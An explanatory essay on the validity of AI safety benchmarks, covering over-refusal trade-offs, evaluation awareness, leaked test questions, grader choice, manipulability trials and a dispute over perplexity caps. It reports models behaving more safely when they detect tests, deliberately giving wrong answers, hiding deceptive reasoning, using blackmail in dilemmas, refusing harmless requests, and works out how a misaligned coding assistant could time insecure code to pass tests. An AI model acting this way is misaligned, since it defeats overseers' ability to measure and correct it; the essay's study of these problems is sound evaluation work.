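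R-Judge's official score has its own flaw. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though they could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

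In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues showed that safety scores can track general capability, so a developer might appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. A year later, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and described problems with their construct validity. Safety scores may still be useful as forecasts despite these results. A more capable model may be safer in some respects, for instance because it understands a warning. But a developer who already knows a model's general capability would learn little from a safety score that only reflects it.

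Wang and colleagues tested for this by measuring general knowledge with two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on a separate set of customer-service tasks. After they controlled for knowledge, none of the three main safety scores was significantly related to success on those tasks. The study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so weaker relationships may exist. In a set of fictional dilemmas, more knowledgeable models were more likely to use blackmail or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour.

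After controlling for knowledge, the strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and a test of jailbreak resistance, at 0.72 across 19 models. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two tests measure something similar, since both score compliance with harmful requests, but not as evidence of safety in general.

Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence of predictive validity than a successful forecast because the benchmarks may share something unrelated to the target. Suppose two scores each consist of general capability, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation will be 1/1.25 = 0.8, but neither score will predict the real failure rate if that rate does not depend on capability.

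Sheahan and Carroll found surprisingly close agreement between two very different tests. They used an AI judge to look for any misaligned behaviour in the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, which come largely from short everyday chats. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misconduct such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

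The two tests may agree because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll think the reason may instead be that Petri's overall score depends heavily on everyday failures, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misconduct. Newer models also tended to do better on both tests, and any two tests on which scores improve with each generation will rank models in a similar order.

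Results from WildChat matched those from Petri far more closely than they matched real use, where the average correlation was 0.57. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers overall scores for models from several companies and the second covers single kinds of failure in five OpenAI models. Finding out which explanation of the agreement is right would require records of real use for all 11 models, which no single company has.

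## How a safety score can rise without a safer model

A new version of a model may score better on a safety benchmark because it is safer. The score may also rise because the model refuses more requests of every kind, recognises that it is being tested, or saw the test questions in training, or because the developer changed how the answers are graded. Training on cases that resemble the test can also raise the score, as Anthropic found with its blackmail scenarios.

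### Refusing more

Many safety benchmarks count how many harmful requests a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Other benchmarks therefore test for over-refusal with questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied how such scores relate to one another. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They analysed these with item response theory, a method from exam design, which treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as an exam question. The chance that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards is

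*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the prompt's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The prompt's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability near *b*. If *b* is 1, a model with an ability of 2 passes 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 95% of the time when *a* is 3. "Ability" only means a tendency to give the rewarded response, which is usually a refusal on a benchmark of harmful requests.

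The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for a few underlying factors that could account for the correlations between these abilities across the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (over-refusal) at the opposite end | – |
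| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

The researchers named the factors to summarise which benchmarks go together, and some of their statistical checks favoured two factors over three. But a single safety factor fitted badly in every analysis.

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who has run one of them learns little from running the other. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, where a high score means the model answers harmless requests. So models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

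Averaging benchmark scores can hide this trade-off. Suppose a developer makes a model stricter, and it gains 10 points on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench but loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. The average of the three rises by 3.3 points, although the model may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the average included only one of the two harmful-request benchmarks, it would not have changed.

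These correlations do not show what happens when a developer changes one model. The models differ in size, age and training, and any of these could affect both kinds of refusal. Even a correlation of −0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, so some models refuse harmful requests reliably and still answer most harmless ones. A developer may be able to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones. Testing this would require training the same model in several ways and measuring both kinds of refusal.

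Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did run one experiment on individual models, though for another purpose. They added an instruction telling each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models' estimated ability on HarmBench's direct requests rose by a median of 1.69, enough to raise the chance of passing a typical prompt (with *a* = 1) from 50% to 84%. The researchers had not retrained the models, so the models would have been no safer for users who did not give this instruction. The experiment also did not measure how many harmless requests the cautious models would refuse.

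A score for refusing harmful requests can also combine several tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a public suite that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five concern harmful requests, but on three of those nearly every model passed nearly every prompt. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67% and still separated the models.

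The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 set in a longer context and 100 to reproduce copyrighted text. If one tendency to refuse governed all the responses, a single ability per model should predict them about as well as several abilities. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them. The best single-ability formula gave the actual response a probability of about 72% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 77% for a formula with a separate ability for each type of prompt. The second formula did better in all five random splits of the data.

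The copyright prompts differed most clearly from the others. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on requests in context, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A developer might therefore raise the HarmBench score by training on fewer song lyrics. If the pass rate on copyright prompts rose from 50% to 90%, the overall score would rise by 10 points, but the model would help with cybercrime as often as before.

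Mixing types of prompt can also make developers look different. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, the two companies' pass rates differed on 13 prompts. When the researchers instead matched models on their ability for one type of prompt at a time, pass rates differed on only one prompt. They do not rule out real differences between the companies, because they estimated the narrower abilities from the same prompts they were checking, which could have hidden those differences.

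Both studies reject the idea that safety is a single ability, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues still estimated one ability per model for all of HarmBench. They used 296 of its prompts and apparently left out the copyright ones, which would remove the sharpest division within the benchmark. But even when Stewart and colleagues left out the copyright prompts, two abilities predicted slightly better than one.

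### Behaving differently when tested

A model's score can also rise if the model behaves more safely when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The comparison requires only that a model behave differently when tested, whether or not it has desires.

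In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, in which case it would write insecure code at random in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. This holds only if it behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a misaligned assistant recognised every test and behaved well in it, passing would be no evidence of alignment and the chance would still be 50%. If it recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 100 would provide evidence, and the chance would fall to about 27%.

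*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to tell tests from real use. It distinguishes this from a model's propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer, which is harder to measure. A model could be very good at spotting tests and still behave the same way in both settings.

Models can also hold information about being tested without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separated test prompts from real conversations. Given one test prompt and one real conversation, the best version of this signal identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that it had noticed the test. The signal also barely predicted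 which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

Training can make models think more about how they will be graded, even if nobody intends this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run on some code. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no such tests. In many of the tests, the model's rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high.

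The researchers then compared the model at the end of this stage with the released version, which had also received safety training. In a test of whether it would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing its metagaming down. In another test, where a high score would supposedly stop the model from being released, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions, such as deliberately giving wrong answers, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

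### Experiments that change awareness

To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its score, researchers have to change that awareness. One method is steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity while it writes. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content, which made the model mention tests much less often and behave worse.

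Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage quoted on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a discussion page. Suppressing one pattern linked to testing led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Steering can damage a model in general, so Anthropic also tried suppressing random patterns, and this had much smaller effects. The difference makes it more likely that awareness of being tested had been improving the score. But the steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without steering, so awareness does not explain all of the improvement between the two models.

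A simpler method is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the task was an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all models and nearly removed it in Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who tested only with such a note would conclude that Opus 4.7 had almost no bias.

Other models react differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) added a similar cue to the instructions of 35 open models. The cue helped weak models and hurt strong ones. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that steering models towards or away from evaluation awareness changed how often they complied with harmful requests, but not always in the same direction.

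The purpose a model attributes to a test may explain part of this variation. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B's written reasoning about risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. To check that these statements affected its behaviour, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted 11 of them into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 changed compliance in the expected direction. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, in which naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one shifted models' success rates in opposite directions.

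Stopping a model from mentioning tests does not necessarily stop it from reacting to them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to add type hints (notes on what kind of value a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in use. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and the other 65.3 points. Type hints are harmless, and the researchers had trained in the difference, so this does not show how common such hidden reactions are. But a developer cannot treat a model's silence about tests as proof that its safety score is sound.

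### Looking for improbable answers

Item response theory offers a way to check a model from its answers alone. Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of passing an easy prompt and a 30% chance of passing a hard one. The chance that it passes only the easy one is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and only the hard one, 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the first is 21 times as likely. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a whole set of answers is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. Examiners use it to look for cheating and careless answers.

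Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on the models they had told to be cautious. One version of the instruction applied to every request, another only to the kind of harm the model handled worst, and a third only when a certain phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
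|---|---|
| Only on its weakest kind of harm | 28 of 31 runs (90%) |
| Only when a phrase appeared | 29 of 30 runs (97%) |
| On every request | 11 of 31 runs (35%) |

The check does poorly in the last case because a model that is more cautious about everything answers in the same pattern as a naturally strict one. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs in every case. But a new model has no earlier estimate, and a real improvement in safety training would also raise the model's ability.

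If 5 models out of 100 were selectively cautious, the check would flag four or five of them along with nine or ten ordinary models. About two thirds of its flags would be wrong, so a flag is a reason to examine a model more closely but not enough to conclude that it is selectively cautious. An auditor could choose a stricter threshold to get fewer false flags, but the check would then miss more selectively cautious models.

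The researchers tested only models that followed an instruction to be cautious, not models that had learned to behave differently through training. They warn that a scheming model that varied its responses more cleverly might be harder to detect. The detection rates therefore do not show how well person-fit would work on a model that changes its behaviour without being told to.

### Leaked test questions

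Contamination of the training data with test questions can raise a score without the developer intending it. This was one of OpenAI's two objections to SWE-bench Verified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured the effect on four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test word for word, with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their reference solutions.

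The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This adjustment is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of the recited questions without having seen them before. Its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7, which is too low to be a fair estimate of how well it programs. But the method counts only exact copies, so it misses questions that the model had seen in different wording or happened not to recite. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that a report of "no contamination detected" holds only for the detection method used and the access the auditor had.

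The 20 benchmarks test knowledge and ability, not safety. Leaked safety prompts could raise a safety score in the same way, since a model could learn the approved response to those requests without becoming more careful about others. This experiment does not show how often that happens.

### Choosing a grader

Most safety benchmarks use a second AI model to judge whether each response is harmful. If a developer changes this grader, the score can change even though every response stays the same.

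Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took the prompts and graders from five benchmarks and tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. The table shows how the five graders rated the same responses to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Grader taken from | What counts as unsafe | Responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer | 97% |
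| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A clear breach of usage policies | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The graders define harm differently, so no single row is the true rate. A developer who switched from the first grader to the last could report a drop from 97% to 12% without changing the model. Very safe and very unsafe models mostly kept their ranks across graders, but models in the middle moved much more, and one tuned for finance moved nine places.

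Small changes in a grader's instructions can have a similar effect. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Xinran Zhang wrote 12 versions of one grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, the grader rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 percentage points. Copyright was the category most sensitive to the instructions, with a swing of 39.6 points across the models. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points.

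Some benchmark scores hardly depend on the grader. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks, replacing the grader changed no score by more than 1.5 points. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts in cybersecurity tests. The choice of grader probably mattered little because these graders had reference answers or fixed answer formats, which left less room for judgment.

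### Selective reporting

A developer can also run several tests and publish only the best results. In Xinran Zhang's figures, DeepSeek V3's average harmful rate over the 12 versions of the instructions was about 26%. Publishing only the result from the most lenient version would roughly halve the reported rate without changing the model or any of its responses.

This shows that developers could report results selectively, but not that any have done so. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively in model cards, the documents they publish about a model. Measured cases of selective reporting of safety results are hard to find, partly because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran but didn't report.

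Developers have similar freedom in choosing which benchmarks to report. If a developer published its model's HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores but not its OR-Bench-Hard score, the published scores would be accurate, but readers could not tell whether the model had become better at recognising harmful requests or had just started refusing more often.

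## How to test a measure for manipulability, and which evaluations to keep out of training

A team can answer Kaner and Bond's tenth question, about what happens when people try to improve a score, by trying to raise the score before relying on it. The team first states what the score is meant to measure and how it will be used, then lists what those being scored could do to raise it. For example, a developer can choose the training data and the instructions, and a model can choose its answers.

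Next, someone tries these actions at least as hard as people will once the score matters, for instance by training a copy of the model to raise the score. Finally, the team compares the gain in score with the gain on a separate check of the target that nobody used while raising the score.

### A worked trial

Suppose a bank wants to use a safety score to train its customer-service assistant. The score is the share of risky requests, such as a caller asking to change someone else's password, that an automatic grader marks as safely handled. For the separate check, fraud specialists read 1,000 new conversations after each change and judge them without seeing the score. The figures in this example are invented.

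| Action | Score | Specialists' check | Check points gained per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on varied examples of confirming a caller's identity | 70% to 82% | 68% to 78% | 0.83 |
| End every reply with a sentence about taking security seriously | 70% to 88% | 68% to 67% | −0.06 |
| Train briefly on the score itself | 70% to 85% | 68% to 76% | 0.53 |
| Continue that training for ten times as long | 85% to 95% | 76% to 71% | −0.50 |

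Chance alone could shift the difference between two checks by about four points, so the one-point fall after adding the sentence could be due to chance. But the added sentence also raised the score by 18 points, even though the assistant handled requests no better than before. The score can therefore be exploited by adding the sentence, although the identity examples can raise it by improving the assistant.

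The long training run shows why the bank should check at several stages. From start to finish, the score rose by 25 points and the check by 3, which looks like a small but real benefit. If the bank checked only at those two points, it would miss that the assistant had been five points safer partway through.

The bank could change the grader so that the sentence earns no points. It would then have to repeat the whole trial with the new grader, just as SuperM2 needed its own study.

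A trial that finds no exploits does not prove that none exist. If 1,000 attempts turn up none, exploits could still occur in up to 0.3% of such attempts, at 95% confidence. A training run that samples a million replies could then reinforce up to 3,000 of them. That limit applies only to replies like those in the trial. A stronger model might fool the grader with an argument the trial model would never have written, so the bank should repeat the trial whenever it adopts a stronger model. The specialists can also make mistakes, and a model that learned to fool both them and the grader would pass.

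### Partial versions already in use

Some researchers make a change that should not affect the score and check whether it does, which is the idea behind transformation invariance in software. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of test prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Stable scores are not enough, however, because a model that refuses everything will get the same score on a refusal test regardless of the prompts' wording.

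Other researchers test a measure by submitting answers they know to be worthless. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested "null models", which give the same reply to every question, on benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. They wrote the reply to confuse the grader, without using the benchmarks' questions. One null model won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. Null models also scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

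This manipulability trial needs no separate check of the target, because a program that ignores the question cannot have become more helpful. But Zheng and colleagues had to design the reply carefully, so the result shows what a determined cheat could achieve, not how inflated ordinary developers' scores are.

Agents can sometimes score well without any such effort. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark for AI agents. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, and the checker accepts an empty response to them. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and passing every task scores 100, an agent that passed half the tasks would score about 19.

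Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Builders use it to check whether an agent needs the tested ability to solve a task, whether the checker's verdict indicates success, and whether they have reported the benchmark's known faults. Zhu and colleagues estimated that faults in tasks or scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. A checklist can contain only faults that someone has already thought of, so it helps with listing the possible actions but doesn't replace looking for new ones.

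### Whether to train on safety evaluations

Some researchers would keep safety evaluations out of training. Once a developer trains on a test, a good result is no longer independent evidence, and the model may have learned to pass the test while keeping the fault. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually hid the signs of deception but kept the behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning, so that monitors can still use it. The drawback of keeping a test out of training is that developers cannot train on it directly to remove the faults it finds.

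A compromise is to train on some evaluations and hold others out. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tried this in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and then ran 26 evaluations unlike the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model mentioned more often that someone was testing it, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

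The held-out evaluations must differ in kind from those used in training. If a developer splits one set of questions at random and uses the same grader for both halves, any trick that fools the grader will raise both scores. Anthropic, for example, needed broader audits to discover that training on blackmail-like dilemmas had little effect on behavior in other situations.

One argument for building measures robust enough to train on is that reinforcement learning always needs some reward, so developers who reserve their best measures for testing will train on worse ones. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Better rewards could have prevented some of that harm, which a held-out test could at best have detected.

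It is hard to know when a measure is robust enough, though. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that some search can exploit almost any proxy, so anyone who claims a measure is robust has to specify how much optimization pressure it can withstand. A developer who relied on such a claim would still want to check it with a different test, so improving the rewards and holding some evaluations out of training seems better than doing either alone. Both companies' published work already combines training on safety data with separate tests, although that doesn't show how strictly they separate the two for every model they release.

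### How a held-out evaluation leaks

A held-out evaluation loses some of its value each time a developer uses it to choose between training runs. Suppose several runs differ only by chance. The models' true safety varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and quirks of the test add independent variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points, and a fifth of their variance reflects differences in true safety. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, choosing the top-scoring run has the following effect on average.

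| Runs to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 30 | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |

The chosen model is a little safer, but four fifths of its gain in score comes from the test's quirks. A second evaluation with different quirks would show only the remaining fifth.

Repeating training until a model passes can do more damage. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing and each new run leaves it just as unsafe, the chance of at least one pass is 52% after seven runs and 88% after twenty. A developer who reported the pass without the failures would give readers very weak evidence. Publishing the number of attempts would help, as would a final evaluation that the developer runs only once.

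Using a held-out evaluation to choose between training runs leaks less information about it than training on it does. Choosing one run from ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of information about the test, while reinforcement learning uses the score of every answer. Developers can probably look at a held-out result a few times without compromising the evaluation. But if they read the failed answers and write training data to fix those cases, they pass on far more information than a choice between runs would, even though the evaluation never enters training.

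### Testing systems that may respond strategically

A model that can adjust its behaviour to pass a test is one of the parties that might act on the score. Kovařík and colleagues propose designing tests for such systems with game theory. They return to the example of the company with the coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it writes no insecure code in them, and then uses it 10,000 times.

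Suppose a misaligned assistant can't tell tests from real use. It gains one point for each insecure program it delivers in real use and nothing for secure ones. If it writes insecure code with probability *p* on every task, its expected gain is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*,

which is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the gain after release. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it will write about ten insecure programs in use. With 2,000 tests, it would halve *p*. Its chance of passing would still be 37%, but it would write only about five. In this model, extra tests limit the harm without making the company more likely to catch the assistant.

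Whether the assistant writes insecure code depends heavily on its preferences. By the paper's formula, it would never do so if it valued delivering a secure program even a thousandth as much as delivering an insecure one, because a program that failed a test would not be released.

Realistic-looking tests can still miss an assistant that writes insecure code only when it sees proof that a task is real. Suppose one real task in a hundred contains such proof, for example a completed payment that no test could include. The assistant could then pass any number of tests and still write about 100 insecure programs in 10,000 uses. Besides making its tests look realistic, the company has to look for features of real use that the tests lack, and either add them to the tests or hide them from the assistant during use.

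Kovařík and colleagues add that if an evaluator cannot recognise harmful code, the assistant can cause harm even in tests without being caught. They present these models as illustrations and warn against treating the results as facts about real systems. They also argue that a language model need not calculate its best strategy to behave this way, because selection can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment they cite, researchers tried to breed digital organisms that reproduced slowly, and measured the rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

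A more serious objection is that a developer cannot confirm that a test is realistic without data from real deployment. To learn whether an unreleased model can tell a test from real deployment, the developer needs to see how it behaves in both. Before release, the only substitute for real deployment is a pretend one, which has to be safe because nobody trusts the model yet. But real use gives an agent some power to do damage, and a capable model could notice that it lacks this power in both the test and the pretend deployment, and correctly identify both as tests.

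The developer could argue that the pretend pair is easier to tell apart than the real pair, and then show that the model fails even on the easier task. But that requires knowing how hard the real pair is, and if every test is set before the release, the date alone could let the model tell tests from deployment. Replaying conversations with an earlier model, as OpenAI does, provides real deployment data for ordinary chats, but it helps much less with agents that will be given powers no earlier model had. The objection therefore limits how much confidence a realistic-looking test can justify, especially for the rare situations in which an agent could do the most harm.

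### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a measure that AI companies could use to set a common limit. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model's loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and better models have lower values.

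Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI draw on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text well. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits on superintelligence and for safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

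Perplexity has advantages as a metric for setting limits. Developers can calculate it without guessing in advance which new abilities to test for, and it would reflect gains from more efficient training, which a limit on computing power would miss. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who considers it a natural one to set limits around.

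Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts part of this case. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the reinforcement learning that follows can add a great deal of ability without changing that loss. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's own version of a general capability index.

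| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. This comparison covers four selected models, but OpenAI's longer record is consistent with it. thezvi notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

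*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov, checks predictive validity more broadly, across 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So even a cap that everyone obeyed honestly would at most halve the rate of progress (the interval is 35% to 75% of the current rate). Ivanov says the figure may not apply to closed models, or to a world with a cap, where companies would put more effort into everything the cap left out.

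How easily developers can manipulate loss depends on whether they want it to be low or high. A developer trying to impress people needs a low loss, which is hard to fake on text the model hasn't seen. Under a cap, a developer gains by reporting a high loss, which is easy to produce by making the model predict text worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be highly capable.

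Less contrived changes also work, at least on a small scale. In *How to cheaply sandbag a perplexity audit*, edwinagnew__ and Angelou (2026) made a small model's perplexity as bad as that of a model less than half its size without affecting its score on a mathematics test. This is the trial described earlier, with mathematics as the separate check. Because it covered only one small model and one subject, it doesn't show how much capability a frontier model would lose. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset is trivial but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

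Some of the other problems are easier to fix. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 60 on the same passage, the one that splits it into 60 tokens averages 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 80 averages 0.75, although neither predicted the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff called such adjustments easy.

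Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would give even honest companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. The measure could then stay below its limit while the danger it was meant to contain increased. This is a strong objection to a cap on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements, though it does not yet specify them.

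Kaplan would also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what the limits are meant to control, but a developer could lower a capability score too, and a model that recognised the test might underperform without being told to. Kovařík and colleagues point out that testing such a model can establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum.

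Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss, too, tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This suggests that low perplexity should trigger stricter safeguards, but high perplexity should not exempt a model from any other test. Companies would still have a reason to inflate their perplexity figures. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies, which would make this harder, particularly if the auditors chose the text themselves and measured the same model that went on to further training.
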